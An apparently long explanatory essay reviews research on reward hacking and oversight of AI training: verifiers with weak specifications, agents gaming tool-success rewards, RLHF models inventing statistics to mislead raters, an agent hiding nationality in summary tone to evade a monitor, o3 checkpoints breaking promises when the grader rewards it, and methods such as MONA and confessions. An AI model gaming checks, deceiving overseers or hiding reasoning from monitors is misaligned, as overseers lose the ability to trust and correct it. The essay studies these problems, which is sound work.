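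A verifier compares a program with a specification. What the user wanted is in neither text, so the verifier can't check it. One of Ma and colleagues' examples is a program that searches a list for a value and returns its position, or the length of the list if the value isn't there. The specification has three conditions:

- The result lies between 0 and the length of the list.
- If the result is less than the length, the value is at that position.
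- The value is at no earlier position.

Suppose the programmer forgets the third condition. A program that always returns the length of the list, without reading any entries, still meets the first two. The verifier certifies it as correct for every list, and the audit finds nothing wrong because the specification hasn't changed. More computation or a better proof wouldn't help, because someone has to notice that the specification permits a useless program.

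The risk grows when a model writes both the specification and the code. Ma and colleagues cite two studies in which models that did this wrote specifications that were too weak.

They also tested whether proofs help with real software. Each task came from an issue in a Python project and called for both a patch to the project and a verified program that modelled the required behaviour. When the agent trained with the annotation helper, up to 88.1% of its attempts had a fully verified program, but at most 72.5% of its patches passed the project's hidden tests, up from 59.6% before training. One possible cause of the gap is that the specification omits behaviour that the tests cover. Another is that the patch behaves differently from the verified program, since the verifier never checks the patch.

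### Following the rules without doing the task

Many rewards check only what an output looks like. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about charts and rewarded only the format of its responses. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

They then tried adding more rules on a different task, in which a model had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. With a reward for response structure that also favoured refusal, a small model exploited the reward in 42.6% of its outputs. Checking for keywords from a reference answer reduced this to 25.5%. But adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised it to 27.7%, and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous cases. A model can pass such a check by naming objects without basing its answer on them.

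On charts, having a large vision-language model check the evidence reduced these exploits. The study also used that model to judge what counted as an exploit, so some of the improvement may come from the model agreeing with itself. Larger policies were less prone to exploit the rules but still did so. When trained with the reward for structure alone, the largest policy, with 32 billion weights, gave worse responses than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons.

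The slide-making agent learned to call its tool for reviewing the presentation instead of making slides. Besides the quality score, it earned 0.01 points for every action that succeeded and lost 0.02 for every one that failed. The review tool always reported success, even if there was no presentation, whereas an attempt to make a slide could fail. After 1,000 training steps, the agent called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides, for a total of 0.35 points.

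The average reward did not reveal the failure, because it rose from about −0.95 to about −0.1 as the agent stopped taking risks. The agent was already useless by step 300. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam also blame the lack of a KL penalty, and they recommend penalizing the use of tools that only report on the work. Verma addressed a related failure in a search agent by making its other rewards depend on a correct answer.

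Fixed formats can also interfere with reflection when there is no training. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, had Qwen3-8B retry questions that require facts from several passages. After each failure, the model reflected either in free text or in a fixed form with five types of error to choose from. The software blocked any word that would break the form, so every reflection was properly structured. Accuracy was 50% with free text and 38% with the form.

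In the first round, 96 of 100 diagnoses blamed the formatting of the answer, and in 58 cases the model repeated that diagnosis until it ran out of attempts. Some of those diagnoses may have been right, since Zhou notes that strict answer matching marked answers wrong for small differences in symbols. The drop in accuracy could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.059). Zhou had chosen the questions partly by whether free-text reflection could solve them, which may have favoured free text. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that a well-formed reflection can miss the real error than it does that forms make reflection worse.

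### An audit that found no hacking

Programs written by a model can provide reliable rewards if the task is narrow enough. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) took true theorems and dropped one condition from each, which often makes the statement false. For example, every even number greater than 2 is composite, but without "greater than 2" the number 2 is a counterexample. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate checking program for each of 4,707 false statements. The researchers then trained a small model to find counterexamples, which it had to give as a single line of code.

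To test the checkers, one of the researchers independently judged 177 of the trained models' answers. The checkers had accepted 101, of which 99 were valid, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid. That is 97.7% accuracy, with no sign that a model had tricked a checker. A single line of code leaves no room for flattery or invented evidence, which probably helped. But even with no hacks among the 101 accepted answers, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, and longer training might produce some.

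The audit also covered only the checkers' verdicts, and the reward did not follow those verdicts exactly. A valid counterexample must meet the remaining conditions and violate the conclusion. By the published formula, the simpler of the two rewards gave a full point for violating the conclusion alone, even when the checkers detected that a condition was not met. In the example above, the answer 3 would earn the point because it is not composite, although it is odd and the condition requires an even number. The model almost never gave such answers to the test problems before training, but they made up about a tenth of its answers after reinforcement learning.

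The other reward gave partial credit for meeting the conditions. The models trained with the two rewards each found valid counterexamples to about half of the test statements. However, the model trained with partial credit recognised only 34% of true theorems as true, compared with 65% for the model trained with the simpler reward. Zouak and colleagues attribute this to the partial credit, which rewards counterexamples that don't work. The same reward also deducted 0.3 points for answering that no counterexample exists, which could have the same effect. Ma and colleagues' large gain from partial credit therefore doesn't show that it is safe in general, especially when every training problem has the same kind of answer.

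### Which errors each kind of checker can find

Suppose a company asks a model for a program that merges duplicate customer accounts, and the program crashes when the list of accounts is empty. A verifier would find this error because it covers every possible input. Unit tests would find it only if one of them used an empty list. A language model applying written principles might or might not find it.

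The program also merges the accounts of a father and son who share a name and live together. It does what the specification requires, so the verifier and any tests based on the same definition accept it. A language model instructed to consider foreseeable harm might flag the merger, because its training data includes text about families. It could also flag harmless programs, and a persuasive comment in the code might cause it to drop a valid warning.

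The message is rude, and it claims that the model tested the program on last year's records, although no test took place. Only the language model can judge the tone, but it can't know that the claim is false if it sees only the message. A simple program could compare the claim with the log of commands, if someone thought to write that check.

Developers can combine both kinds of checker, but if they add the scores, a polite message can make up for a false claim. Ma and colleagues avoided this in their reward by withholding the bonus from any submission that assumed what it should have proved, and by deducting more points than the submission could still earn.

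## What changes when the reward is an overseer's approval?

Written rules cover only the cases their writers thought of. An overseer can instead judge each action as the model proposes it, including actions that no rule mentions. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed building entire agents around these judgements.

### Approval-directed agents

Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay by Christiano, compares two designs for an agent. A goal-directed agent has a utility function U, which scores outcomes, and it tries to bring about an outcome with a high score. An approval-directed agent picks the action a with the highest value of

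V(a) = how good the operator would judge a to be, after reflection

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to shorten its waiting list. If U depends only on the number of names on the list, the goal-directed agent can raise its score by removing every patient who misses a phone call. The approval-directed agent does this only if the hospital's manager would approve of it on reflection.

The proposal grew out of a worry about powerful goal-directed machines. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* says that if these machines become as intelligent as people, their goals may shape the future as much as ours do. Even a small mistake in U could then do great damage, because the agent would use all its ability to exploit the mistake. The agent might also resist correction, since a corrected agent would no longer pursue U. An approval-directed agent has no such reason to resist, as long as its overseer would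 disapprove of resistance.

Approving actions is also easier for the overseer than scoring outcomes properly, which would require evaluating everything an action leads to, perhaps far into the future. An overseer who approves actions only has to recognise a sensible next step, and can correct the agent at the step after that. Supporters therefore think the overseer may need to be only slightly more capable than the agent. Christiano expected approval-directed agents to be about as useful as goal-directed ones in most situations, and easier to define.

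A developer can't compute V because nobody can ask the operator to reflect on every possible action, so the agent needs a learned model that predicts the operator's judgement. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano records that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, doubted the robustness of this approach because the predictor would form its own generalisations about people. These might fit ordinary actions but fail on strange ones. An agent that searched every possible action for the highest predicted approval would then tend to find the strange ones, much as policies find the flaws in learned reward models. Some defenders reply that an agent can act on predicted approval without searching as hard for the maximum, and that its errors would then be more likely to reduce its usefulness than to make it dangerous.

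The overseer may also lack information that the agent has. If an agent knows that a supplier is about to go bankrupt and leaves this out of a purchase order, its manager may approve the order. The argument that a slightly more capable overseer is enough assumes that the overseer can find out what the agent knows.

### How approval can reward persuasion

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses much quicker judgements than V requires. Raters may spend only a minute on each answer, and a wrong answer that looks right to them gets as much reward as a right one.

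Suppose people approve 90% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and the model is right half the time. Its approval rate is 65%. That rate would rise to 75% if the model became right 70% of the time, or if it got no more answers right but its wrong answers became convincing enough for people to approve 60% of them. Both changes increase the reward equally, so training will favour whichever is easier to learn.

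*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training. The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, to judge the arguments, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Each person had three minutes to judge an argument or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

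The question-answering model trained with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the problem's two easiest tests, and 0 otherwise. The table compares the judges' verdicts before and after reinforcement learning. Its middle column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

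| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers judged right | All verdicts that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance at choosing between the two answers. They still used the full three minutes on each argument, so they had not become careless. On programs, they spent slightly longer than before (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

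After training, the question-answering model's arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a judge cited them as the reason for agreeing. The coding model's programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges relied on running tests. One faulty program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's own tests. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the problem's own tests but failed its judge's first test.

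The programming result is less direct evidence about approval, because no human judgement went into that reward. Wen and colleagues based it on the two easiest tests, after a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63). The model may just have learned to write programs that pass simple tests, which then fooled people who used simple tests. In another comparison, models trained on true correctness misled the judges far less often and did become more accurate, so the problem came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

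The time limits probably made the problem worse. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so the judges often had to rely on the model's account of the passage. Both models were also small, with 7 billion weights. The experiment is a reasonable imitation of hurried ratings, but it doesn't show how well an expert with several hours would do.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe of the model's internals. The probe detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on the models in this study. Methods that catch deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that training made convincing by accident.

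In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing overseers a simulated outcome of the model's advice before they rate it. This could expose a persuasive but bad recommendation, although it makes approval partly an outcome reward again. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that using an automatic monitor to penalise bad behaviour has a similar weakness to human approval, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their method instead confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of weights, and deletes those weights after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this could also remove undetected cheating.

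### MONA: approval without later rewards

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, introduced a method for training agents with an overseer's approval. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method targets multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward for a later one.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the agent's action at step i to maximise the expected value of

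rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Each r is the reward for one step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. An action gets credit for every later reward that it helps to bring about, even if it does so by corrupting the evaluation. MONA maximises only

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ

Here rᵢᴵ is the immediate reward for the step, and rᵢᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

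In one of the experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for its own code. Each problem had two steps:

1. The model wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A fixed copy of Gemini scored every test for whether the input was valid and the expected output correct, but did not consider whether the tests covered the whole problem. The average score, from 0 to 1, counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code.
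2. The model wrote the code. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, less a small penalty for length.

Suppose a model writes ten varied and correct tests, and its code passes six of them. Leaving aside the minor terms, it earns 0.1 for the tests and 0.6 for the code. If it instead writes ten copies of one easy test, it earns 0.1 for the tests and 1.0 for the code. With γ at 1, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with 0.7 in the first case and 1.1 in the second, so the copies become more common. MONA credits that step with 0.1 in both cases, so the easy pass in the second step can't reinforce the choice of tests in the first.

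The real models behaved much like this. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, each with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its code returned the list unchanged, which passed all ten tests and was eight characters shorter than code that sorted it. Later it learned to return a constant. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more reward, but MONA's code did better on separate tests that the models had not written.

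MONA may still slightly favour easy tests, because their expected outputs are easier to get right. Under the scoring rules, one valid test with a wrong expected output would lower the reward for the first step from 0.1 to 0.093. This incentive is much weaker than the difference of 0.4 under ordinary training, but a longer run might reveal its effects. The starting point was also artificial. Gemini already wrote good code, so the researchers instructed it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

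### A hidden signal in loan applications

Another experiment tested whether an agent would pass information to itself in a disguised form. The agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only that summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the "right" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's cash flow predicted the decision only 70% of the time.

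A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that used only cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about that. The agent with ordinary training scored higher, although the monitor found almost no mentions of nationality. This agent had learned to describe the finances of English applicants more negatively, then to use the summary's tone in its decision. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and left everything else unchanged, its score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

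Farquhar and colleagues conclude that training against a monitor can lead models to hide their reasoning, but their results weaken that explanation for this case. In one run they accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned points for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The reward for the final decision seems to have been enough to produce the hidden signal without pressure from the monitor.

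The experiment also shows why the overseer should not base approval on results. In one version, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the outcome served as the summary's approval. The agent learned to influence the frozen copy through tone, and the hack returned even though training still optimised only one step at a time. Simulated outcomes, which Liang and colleagues use to expose bad advice, can therefore bring back the problem that MONA removes. An overseer who sees the outcome may be harder to persuade, but the agent can again earn credit for causing good-looking outcomes in ways the overseer doesn't understand.

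### What MONA gives up

An agent that is rewarded only for steps that look useful to its overseer will miss good plans the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later judged it brilliant. Ordinary reinforcement learning could discover the move because winning a game of Go is exactly defined. An overseer who judged each move would probably have discouraged it.

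An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. If the approval for each action equals the future reward an expert would expect to earn after it, then perfect optimisation gives a policy at least as good as the expert's. The agent can compare more actions than the expert would think of, and judging an action is often easier than finding it. But the guarantee depends on accurate approval, which is hard to provide in an unfamiliar task.

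Farquhar and colleagues varied the accuracy in a simple grid game. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per move. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to push in only one. It could cheat by blocking the camera with one box, pushing in the other, and then pushing in the first. An honest route of 5 moves would score 0.95 and a cheat of 15 moves would score 1.85, so ordinary training would favour the cheat.

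With accurate approval, MONA trained the agent to take the honest route, even when the agent always cheated at the start of training. With noisier approval, the agent failed at the task more often. Counting rewards from a few later moves helped it succeed, but counting too many brought the cheating back. A developer could choose how many moves to count in this game because the right behaviour was known. In a real task, it may be unclear whether a higher reward comes from better work or from a hack.

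MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output, without solving the problem. The invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' experiment are also a single-step hack, because the model invents them in the same answer that gets approved. MONA removes the agent's incentive to prepare for future rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current action.

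Smaller steps make this problem easier to manage, since an overseer can check one database query more easily than a finished research project. But they also require more judgements and leave less room for the agent's own ideas. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and other methods that help the overseer find errors. In January 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring first.

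Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model. Richard Ngo, a critic of the approach, warned in 2020 that a model might learn to plan for itself within a task. A model trained on human writing may already be able to do this, and MONA only avoids rewarding it for the results.

### Do models come to aim at the grader?

A model can learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both models behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

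They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behaviour. This differs from reward hacking, which a model can learn as a fixed trick without any idea of a grader. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a harmless feature of code, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They generate thousands of articles, memos and other documents. One set describes a world where the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones. Another set describes the reverse.
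3. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses single quotation marks.

The documents describe only the preferences, never a model acting on them, so the model can't simply imitate the behaviour. The preferences aren't stated in the prompt, though that would be simpler, because a capable model might not believe them or might recognise the test. The parties have opposing preferences because, in early trials with only one preference, a model that learned what one party wanted often inferred that the others wanted the same.

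If R₁ is the rate of single quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and R₂ the rate when users do, the measure of reward-seeking is

ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

Rates of 80% and 50% give a gap of about 1.4, and equal rates give a gap of zero. A negative gap means the model sides with users.

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The measurements were correct for the first and third versions on all four sets of tasks. But on three of the four, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly over users. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and the original model already leaned towards the grader. The documents might also contain an unnoticed bias towards the grader. Changes between versions of one model are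 therefore better evidence than the size of any single gap, because a constant bias in the documents would affect each version similarly.

They then measured four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during reinforcement learning, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps among those other parties changed little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described. The gap in favour of the grader clearly grew on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some longer tasks.

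Another test measured the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
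|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint usually did what it believed the grader rewarded, even against the wishes of the company's leadership. In one response, it recalled that the leadership regarded broken promises as unacceptable, reasoned that the grader would run tests, then made a promise and broke it. The results were similar on a task about falsifying reports.

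The late checkpoint had broken promises about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught it to. The documents in which the grader rewarded honesty had the large effect, cutting the rate to 9%. This suggests that a reward-seeking model can behave well when it expects good behaviour to be rewarded, but may stop doing so when it expects something else. Højmark and colleagues therefore warn that such a model could do well on safety tests and behave badly where nobody is checking.

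Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flawed tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. These measurements mainly cover coding tasks, and the o3 checkpoints are not the released model. The measurements also don't show whether MONA would help. A model trained with MONA gains nothing from planning for later rewards, but it could still learn to aim at the overseer's approval of each step.

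### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Developers often respond to a model's bad habit by training it on a wider range of tasks, so that a trick that works on one fails on the others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, suggests that this could make reward-seeking more common. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a model's traits spread or decline during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

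Training on more kinds of task weakens tricks that work on only one kind, without weakening a habit of working out what the grader checks. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, split evenly among the kinds of task. With 10 kinds, 100 updates can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind. With 500 kinds, only two can. All 1,000 could reinforce the habit of working out what the grader checks in both cases.

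*Physics of RL*, a separate analysis, uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis. In that model, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the training must be, and the relationship is roughly a power law.

The o3 results fit these predictions but don't test them, because the later checkpoints had more training, but not necessarily more varied training. A direct test would hold computation fixed, change only the number of task types, and measure reward-seeking at the end of training.

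Like reward-seeking, arithmetic, careful checking and trying to do what the user asked all work across many tasks. Reward-seeking gets more reward than honest effort only where a grader rewards something other than the intended result. Better graders would remove that advantage, but if they rewarded the intended behaviour in every task, a reward-seeking model would also get full reward, so training wouldn't push it to change.

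## Can a model be trained to report its doubts and failures honestly?

An overseer reading an answer often can't tell whether the model knew it or guessed, or whether the model ignored an awkward instruction. The model may have that information, so developers have tried to train models to report it. Some methods teach a model to state how confident it is, or to give no answer when its confidence is too low. Others teach it to write a separate report on its answer's shortcomings.

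### Why a reward for right answers favours guessing

When questions have known answers, training usually gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Over 100 questions, a model with a 20% chance of guessing each one correctly would average 20 points by always guessing, since the 80 or so wrong answers lose no points, and would get 0 by always saying "I don't know". Training therefore makes the model guess more often and admit uncertainty less often.

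This reward does not depend on stated confidence either. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. They then asked the model how confident it was in each answer, sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence, and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The calibration error, which is the average of these gaps weighted by the number of answers in each band, was 0.37. The model got 37% of the questions wrong, so it was no better calibrated than a model that always claims to be certain.

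### The Brier score

In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts that penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the result. Let q be a model's stated confidence and p its true chance of being right. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the last term. The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model minimizes its average loss by stating its true probability of being right. If that probability is 70%, its average loss is 0.21 when it says 70%, 0.25 when it says 50% and 0.30 when it says 100%.

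If the penalty were the gap itself rather than its square, the same model would lose 0.42 on average by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%. DeepSeek's reward for a prover's assessment of its own proofs used the unsquared gap, which is why the prover scored best by calling a proof perfect even though it had a 40% chance of being wrong.

Used alone, the Brier score has a serious flaw. A model that gives an absurd answer and states 0% confidence pays no penalty at all, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success costs 0.24. Damani and colleagues therefore add the usual point for a right answer. A model that states its true probability then earns, on average,

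p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected reward rises with p, the probability that the answer is right, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and accurately stating that probability. The honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0 for an absurd answer.

In RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence level. During training, the researchers removed one or both of the relevant passages from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training, and with a second model trained to estimate whether the ordinarily trained model's answers are right.

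| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On other kinds of question, RLCR improved calibration while ordinary training worsened it, but the RLCR model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points. When the model gave several conflicting answers to one of these unfamiliar questions, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

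A model can also have a low calibration error when its confidence scores don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that stated 62% confidence in every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA, because about 62% of its answers would be right. Its average Brier penalty would be about 0.24, and the RLCR model's was 0.21. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the RLCR model assigned more confidence to the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It can tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but much less well than a reader might assume from its calibration error of 0.03.

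Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 0.09.

### When a confidence reward favours wrong answers

Other ways of scoring confidence also give a model the highest average reward for stating its true confidence in a given answer, but they can reward a worse answer more. The logarithmic score, for example, adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If a right answer also earns one point, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The deliberate mistake earns more on average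 whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it can arise on practical sets of questions. It also proves a simple test for whether a reward that already favours honest confidence prevents such hacking: when stated confidence is near zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The Brier score alone fails, because a right answer given with 0% confidence loses a point and a wrong one loses nothing. RLCR's reward only just passes, because both earn zero. If the Brier penalty had twice the weight, a model with less than a 50% chance of being right would again earn more by making a deliberate mistake.

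Developers can still choose, among the rewards that pass, which kind of error to penalise more. For a stated confidence q, one of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 70%, saying 90% lowers the average reward by 0.13 points, while saying 50% lowers it by 0.05. In their experiments, models trained on such rewards tended towards underconfidence, as the formulas predict. That could be useful in medicine, where an overconfident answer may do more harm than a hesitant one.

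### Answering only above a chosen confidence

A stated confidence leaves the user to decide when to rely on an answer. Alternatively, the user can set a target in the prompt, such as 80%, and the model can answer only if it expects to be right at least that often. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to do this. For a target t, the basic reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right earns, on average,

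p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

A model gains points on average by answering only if its chance of being right is greater than the confidence target. With a target of 80%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4. A model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.5 points on average by answering, so it should abstain, while one with a 90% chance would gain 0.5.

In an earlier attempt to train with this reward, the model behaved almost the same whatever target it was given. He et al. trace the failure to the common practice of dividing rewards by their spread within each group of outputs. For a group of four right and four wrong answers, a 50% target gives rewards of 1 and −1, while a 90% target gives rewards of 1 and −9, with an average of −4. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread gives +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones in both cases, so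 the target has no effect on the update. The target affects the update only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

He and colleagues stopped dividing by the spread. Wrong answers under high targets then produced updates large enough to outweigh all the others. The researchers therefore multiplied all the rewards for a target by (1 − t)ᵇ and raised b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. Multiplying every reward for a target by the same positive number doesn't change whether answering or abstaining gives a higher reward.

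In tests on eight sets of questions, a model with 4 billion weights abstained on about 19% of questions when the target was 10%, and on about 49% when the target was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, so it responded to the target but still fell short of 90%. On a set of 100 questions, these averages would mean about 16 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones at the higher target.

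### A separate report with a separate reward

Confidence and abstention suit questions with a single right answer. A model can also fail by ignoring an instruction, cheating on a test or doing only part of a task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for training models to report such failures. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a confession, a separate report that lists:

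- every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have met
- whether the answer met each one, with reasons
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, from the Center for AI Safety, the confession training took place 25% of the time, separately from the training on tasks.

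The judge that scores confessions can make mistakes, and the model could try to exploit them. Barak, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that honesty is still the easiest way to earn the reward. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the task's judge, so cheating earns more reward on average. If a false confession would also fool the confession judge 50% of the time, confessing honestly earns more reward as long as that judge accepts true confessions more than 50% of the time. They expect it will, because a judge can check a fault the model points out more easily than it can search an answer for every possible fault.

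This argument depends on keeping the rewards separate. Say a model earned 1 point by cheating, and the judge gives another point for 90% of true admissions and 50% of false denials. The model would then average 1.9 points if it admitted cheating and 1.5 if it denied it. If admitting also meant losing the original point, the model would average only 0.9 by admitting and would do better to lie. For a similar reason, the newsletter warns against using confessions to train away bad behaviour, since this could favour both models that behave well and models that behave badly and hide it.

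In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model had an average 4.4% probability of breaking its instructions and not confessing. The share of violations that it concealed or missed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of the tests, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

### A judge fooled by answers but not by confessions

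The best evidence for the argument comes from an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both answers and confessions. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, for example alternating between 12 and 18. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write the required number after each sentence whether or not the count was correct. In a letter from a chef, it labelled an 11-word opening sentence "(12)".

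As training went on, the judge missed more and more of these failures, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every time it had broken the word limits. In its confession about the chef's letter, it reported that it had tried to alternate the counts, and had even labelled the sentences, but had not met the requirement. Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were also highly accurate when the model had followed the instructions, which would not be true of a model that always confessed.

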